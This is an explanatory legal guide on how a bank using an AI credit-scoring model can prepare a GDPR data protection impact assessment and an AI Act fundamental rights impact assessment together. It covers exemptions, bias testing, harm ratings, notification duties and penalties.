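The bank may need only a DPIA if it uses an older scoring model, because the amended Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts unchanged models that were on the market before 2 December 2027. The article refers to "operators", which the Act defines to include deployers. Recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains the exemption as a way to give providers enough time, and does not mention deployers. One could argue from this that a bank which first uses an old model in 2029 should still carry out a FRIA, but a recital cannot override the article.

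The exemption also frees the provider from its duty to give deployers information about the system, but the bank must still carry out a DPIA. A bank that buys an older model should therefore require that information in the contract. It should also ask when the first unit went on the market and how the design has changed since.

The 2030 deadline for public authorities applies only to systems "intended to be used by public authorities", so a private company that provides a public service may not have to meet it. If such a company ran a school and used an older grading system sold only to private schools, it could be exempt for as long as the system's design stayed the same.

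### Getting the provider's information

Article 13 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the amendments marked, requires the provider to supply instructions for use. They must include:

- the system's intended purpose;
- its accuracy, and the circumstances that could reduce it;
- foreseeable circumstances in which using it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
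- the human oversight measures;
- its expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs.

Article 27(1)(d) requires the bank to take this information into account in the FRIA, and Article 26(9) requires the bank to use it in the DPIA.

The provider only has to report how the system performs for specific groups "when appropriate", so it might state that the model wrongly refuses 1% of applicants and give no figure for recent migrants. The bank should ask for error rates by length of credit history and length of residence, preferably before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another supplier.

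The bank can also run the model on past applications and count how often it would have refused someone who repaid. But the bank doesn't know whether the people it turned away would have repaid, so the trial could underestimate the disparity if the old process was already harsh on migrants. The trial also processes personal data, so the bank should start its DPIA before the trial.

To test directly for ethnic bias, the bank would need data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR normally prohibits it from processing. An exception allows such processing to detect and correct bias, and the 2026 amendment extends it to deployers of high-risk systems. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Processing under the exception must be strictly necessary, and the bank may not use it if other data, including synthetic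 or anonymised data, would work. The bank must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. Length of residence is not one of the GDPR's specially protected categories, so the bank should probably test for bias using that first.

### Describing the use and listing the harms

The bank can then describe the use once, in enough detail for both laws. The description would cover what data the model receives, how loan officers use the score, and how long and how often the bank plans to use the system. At 40,000 applications a year, the bank would score about 160 people each working day.

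The description should state both the bank's purpose in processing the data and the provider's intended purpose for the system, so that the bank finds any mismatch before it rates the risks. If the provider intends the model only for consumer loans and the bank also uses it for mortgages, the bank is violating Article 26(1), which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use.

When it lists the harms, the bank should use whichever law is broader on the point in question:

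- **Interests:** it follows the wide reading of "rights and freedoms" and includes economic losses.
- **People:** it follows Article 27 and includes everyone affected, with or without data in its files.
- **Causes:** it includes harm from any part of the AI system's use, and from processing outside the AI system, such as storing old application files.

It then marks the Charter rights involved:

| Harm | Who suffers it | Charter right | Where it belongs |
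|---|---|---|---|
| The bank wrongly refuses migrants six times as often | Recent migrants | Non-discrimination (Article 21) | Both |
| A reliable applicant has to borrow at a higher rate | Applicants | None clearly | DPIA on the wide reading; optional in the FRIA |
| A refused mortgage costs a family its house | Applicants and their children | Possibly home and family life (Article 7) and the rights of the child (Article 24) | Both |
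| Homes lose value in a postcode that the model marks down | Homeowners who never applied | Doubtful | FRIA as a "risk of harm"; DPIA if it covers all natural persons |
| An old application file reveals a hidden address | The applicant in hiding | Private life (Article 7) and data protection (Article 8) | DPIA; FRIA only if the AI system's use contributes |

The bank shouldn't delete a harm just because the third column is empty. That column shows which effects the bank may weigh freely against its commercial aims and which need a legal justification. Making a broad list takes little effort, and it is easier to leave a row out of one document than to find out after a complaint that it was missing from both.

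### From ratings to a decision

The bank can rate every row on one scale, again with separate ratings for migrants and for mortgages.

To test necessity and proportionality, the bank asks whether it needs each item of data it collects, such as the 24 months of transactions, and whether a simpler method than its model would predict repayment about as well with less harm to migrants. The bank can write both parts of the test in the DPIA and refer to them in the FRIA.

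The deployer must next address safeguards, including human oversight. Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, the people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A loan officer who needs a manager's approval to reverse a refusal, but not to confirm one, arguably lacks that authority.

The bank also has to plan how it will explain refusals. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right. The Consumer Credit Directive provides it for consumer loans, so Article 86 matters more for mortgages, especially when a loan officer decides on the basis of the score and Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply. Article 86 gives the applicant a right to an explanation but not to a review. The bank could offer all applicants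 the explanation and review that the directive gives consumers.

Finally, the bank decides whether to use the system, change it or abandon it. Someone with the authority to cancel the purchase should make this decision. The data protection officer must advise on the DPIA, but the controller remains responsible for the decision.

### What the two documents can share

The bank may copy from its DPIA into its FRIA or refer to it. Most of the factual work needs doing only once:

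| Part | Shared | Specific to the DPIA | Specific to the FRIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Purposes, data and the loan officers' work | Storage periods and who receives the data | How the use fits the provider's intended purpose |
| People | Applicants and vulnerable groups | None | Other affected persons, if the DPIA covers only data subjects |
| Risks | Error rates, ratings and the Charter rights involved | Harm from data processing outside the AI system | Harm that does not come from personal data |
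| Justification | Whether the bank needs the model | Whether it needs each item of data | No express requirement |
| Measures | Safeguards that prevent wrong refusals | Data security and proof of compliance with the GDPR | Oversight under the provider's instructions, and governance and complaints if harm occurs |

It may be wiser for the bank to copy the relevant paragraphs of the DPIA into the FRIA template than to cross-refer to them. Article 27(3) requires the bank to send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, but does not expressly require it to attach the DPIA. If the template only cites sections of the DPIA, the authority may receive references to a document it does not have. It would then probably request the DPIA, including security details unrelated to the scoring model. Copying lets the bank choose what to send.

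Other authorities may read the FRIA. Under the amended Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request AI Act documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. That authority must obtain them from the deployer where necessary. A passage that only data protection specialists can understand would be of little use to these readers.

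### Joint guidelines

The European Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, but they do not appear to have published a draft yet. They endorsed their first joint guidelines, on the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, in October 2025, according to the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* (2025).

The dates for the AI Act guidelines have kept moving. In a joint opinion on the bill that became the Digital Omnibus on AI, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, expected them later in 2026. In March, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments* that a consultation draft would follow in the coming months. By June, Roccia wrote that a draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. Pliauškaitė's round-up of EU digital policy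 in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, dated 3 December, covers November's developments but doesn't mention the guidelines.

Pažereckaitė's conference remarks are the best available preview of the guidelines, which will cover transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples. They could also confirm that an organisation may cover the DPIA and the FRIA in one document. She described DPIAs as more "horizontal" and FRIAs as concerned with specific cases, though a DPIA also examines a controller's specific processing. Her remarks do not bind the EDPB, so the bank should follow the two laws and treat the preview as encouragement to prepare one file.

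### Two ways of combining the assessments

The Catalan authority's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is already such a file. It runs to 64 pages in four parts:

| Part | Contents | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | Data, processing operations, the AI system and the organisations involved | 9 pages |
| 2. Need for each assessment | Separate checks for the DPIA and the FRIA | 7 pages |
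| 3. DPIA | Necessity and the GDPR's principles, data subjects' rights, and data security risks | 40 pages |
| 4. FRIA | A scoping questionnaire and the Catalan rating tables | 5 pages |

The form opens with questions that apply to both laws. One is whether the use of AI could affect the fundamental rights of the individuals concerned "or third parties", so the bank would have to consider the refused couple's children from the start. Another is whether less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data, could achieve the same results. The form's stated aim is to control risks to "rights and freedoms" that arise from personal data or the use of AI, which extends the GDPR's phrase to both assessments.

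What each part rates matters more than its length. In the DPIA part, the headings for impact, probability and residual risk all come under data security. The full rating tables for rights such as non-discrimination are in the FRIA part. The supermarket chain, which needs only a DPIA, could therefore stop before reaching those tables and rate the theft of CVs more carefully than unfair rankings. The chain would do better to complete the FRIA tables voluntarily, or at least use them for the short DPIA section on "risks to people".

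The contents list also has no headings for complaints, for consulting or notifying an authority, or for the final decision, so the bank would have to add them. The bank also could not send the Catalan form in place of the Commission's final template.

Pandit and Rintamäki's academic model combines the information needed for the two assessments rather than their forms. The bank would record each fact once, such as the purpose or the groups affected, and software could then use it in either assessment. This suits a bank with many AI systems, because changing a fact once could update every document that uses it. The model sets out what information each law requires, but it has no scale for severity and no rule for deciding when a risk is too high, so the bank would still need a rating method such as the Catalan one.

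### Notifying one authority and consulting another

The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of its FRIA results, however low the risks. For a bank, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor, under Article 74(6) of the AI Act. Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve the results or reply, and it sets no waiting period. A deployer may be exempt from notifying only if an authority has urgently allowed the system onto the market under Article 46(1), for example for public security.

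By contrast, the bank keeps the DPIA internal unless the residual risk is high, in which case it must consult the data protection authority and wait up to 14 weeks. The authority therefore hears about fewer cases but can intervene before the bank scores its first applicant.

Under Article 26(8) of the AI Act, public authorities must also register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has not registered there. The ambulance service would have to check the provider's registration even though it owes no DPIA.

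The GDPR requires the bank to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives where appropriate, but Article 27 does not. One consultation can serve both assessments if the bank also invites people who are not its customers. A migrants' advice centre, for example, may know why people with good rent records have no credit history, and could speak for families who would not answer a bank's survey.

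### When the two assessments give different levels

Neither law specifies which rating prevails if the DPIA and the FRIA ratings differ. Each rating has consequences only under its own law, so the bank must still consult the data protection authority about a high risk in the DPIA even if the FRIA rating is low. A high FRIA rating does not on its own require that consultation.

The bank's earlier ratings produce this problem. After the bank decides to accept rent payments, its DPIA score for a migrant's chance of losing a mortgage is 6, below its threshold of 8. But on the Catalan tables, the impact on non-discrimination stays high until the bank also adds a fast review.

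To find out why, the bank should check whether both ratings concern the same harm, people, safeguards and scale. Here both ratings can be correct, because the 6 is for losing a loan and the high rating is for discrimination. But the DPIA is incomplete, because it should also cover discrimination that results from processing personal data. The bank should add a row for discrimination, and if it carries over the reasoning from the FRIA, that risk will also be high in the DPIA. It can then add the fast review and rate both again, or consult the data protection authority.

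| DPIA | FRIA | What the bank should do |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Reduce the risk, or consult the data protection authority before use |
| High | Not high | The same, and check whether the FRIA omits a harm to a Charter right |
| Not high | High | Check whether the harm comes from processing personal data; if so, correct the DPIA and reduce the risk or consult |
| Not high | Not high | Go ahead if the use is lawful |

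In every row, the bank must still notify the market surveillance authority of the FRIA results before or soon after it starts using the system. The Act sets no exact deadline.

The ratings need not match when only one law covers the harm. The ambulance service could have a high rating in its FRIA and no DPIA at all, and it would not have to consult anyone before using its system. A leak of old application files could be a high risk in the bank's DPIA but not belong in its FRIA. The bank should, however, avoid giving two authorities different accounts of the same refusals. If it tells the financial supervisor that discrimination is a high risk but rates it low in its DPIA, either authority could reasonably ask which rating the bank believes.

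### Keeping the assessments up to date

The deployer must review the DPIA when the risk changes and update the FRIA when any of its six required elements changes, so one may need updating when the other does not.

If the bank starts to rescore existing borrowers every month, it must update the FRIA because the frequency of use has changed, even if it thinks the risk is the same. If hackers begin to target the software that stores its application files, the bank must review the DPIA, but the FRIA might need no change.

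A shared file makes both kinds of change easier to catch, provided that someone looks at the results. The bank could compare refusal rates for migrants and other applicants every quarter, and review both assessments if the gap widens. Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That may be too short to see whether borrowers repay, so the bank will also need longer-term figures, within the GDPR's limits on storage.

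The AI Act does not make clear whether the bank must notify the authority again after an update. Article 27(3) requires notification after the deployer has performed the assessment, whereas Article 27(2) refers to updating "the information". A bank that found a much larger disparity would be unwise to rely on that difference in wording as a reason not to notify again.

### Penalties

The AI Act's main list of fines, in Article 99(4), does not cover a deployer's failure to carry out the FRIA required by Article 27. The deployer duties it lists are those in Article 26 and the transparency duties in Article 50. Breaching them can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

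Article 26(9) requires deployers to use the provider's information in their DPIA, so a bank that ignores that information there could face the Article 99(4) fine. Oddly, the bank could not face that fine solely for never carrying out a FRIA.

The gap may well be deliberate, because the legislators added an item to Article 99(4) in 2026 and still left out Article 27. In the same amendment, they allowed the Commission's AI Office to fine the operators it supervises for breaches "not listed in Article 99(4)", so they knew the list was incomplete. This power mainly covers companies that build AI systems on their own general-purpose models, and very large online platforms and search engines, so it would not normally apply to a bank that buys a scoring system from a software company.

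Failing to carry out a FRIA is still an infringement. Article 99(1) requires each member state to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any breach of the Act by an operator, and these may include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. The penalty for the same failure could therefore differ between countries. Each state also decides how far to fine its own public bodies, which are many of the deployers that must carry out FRIAs.

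Article 83(4) of the GDPR, by contrast, covers Articles 35 and 36 expressly. For a bank with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fines would be:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| No DPIA, or no consultation when the GDPR requires it | €20 million (2% of turnover) |
| Breach of a deployer's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act | €30 million (3% of turnover) |
| No FRIA | Whatever national law provides |

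The AI Act limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to the lower of the two amounts, so a small lender with a turnover of €5 million would face at most €150,000 for breaching Article 26. The GDPR has no such rule, so the same lender could still be fined up to €10 million for a missing DPIA, although any fine must be proportionate.

Article 99(5) of the AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information "in reply to a request". The bank sends its FRIA results without waiting for a request, so the clause may not cover a misleading original notification. It would apply if the financial supervisor asked how often the model wrongly refuses migrants and the bank gave only the overall rate of 1%.
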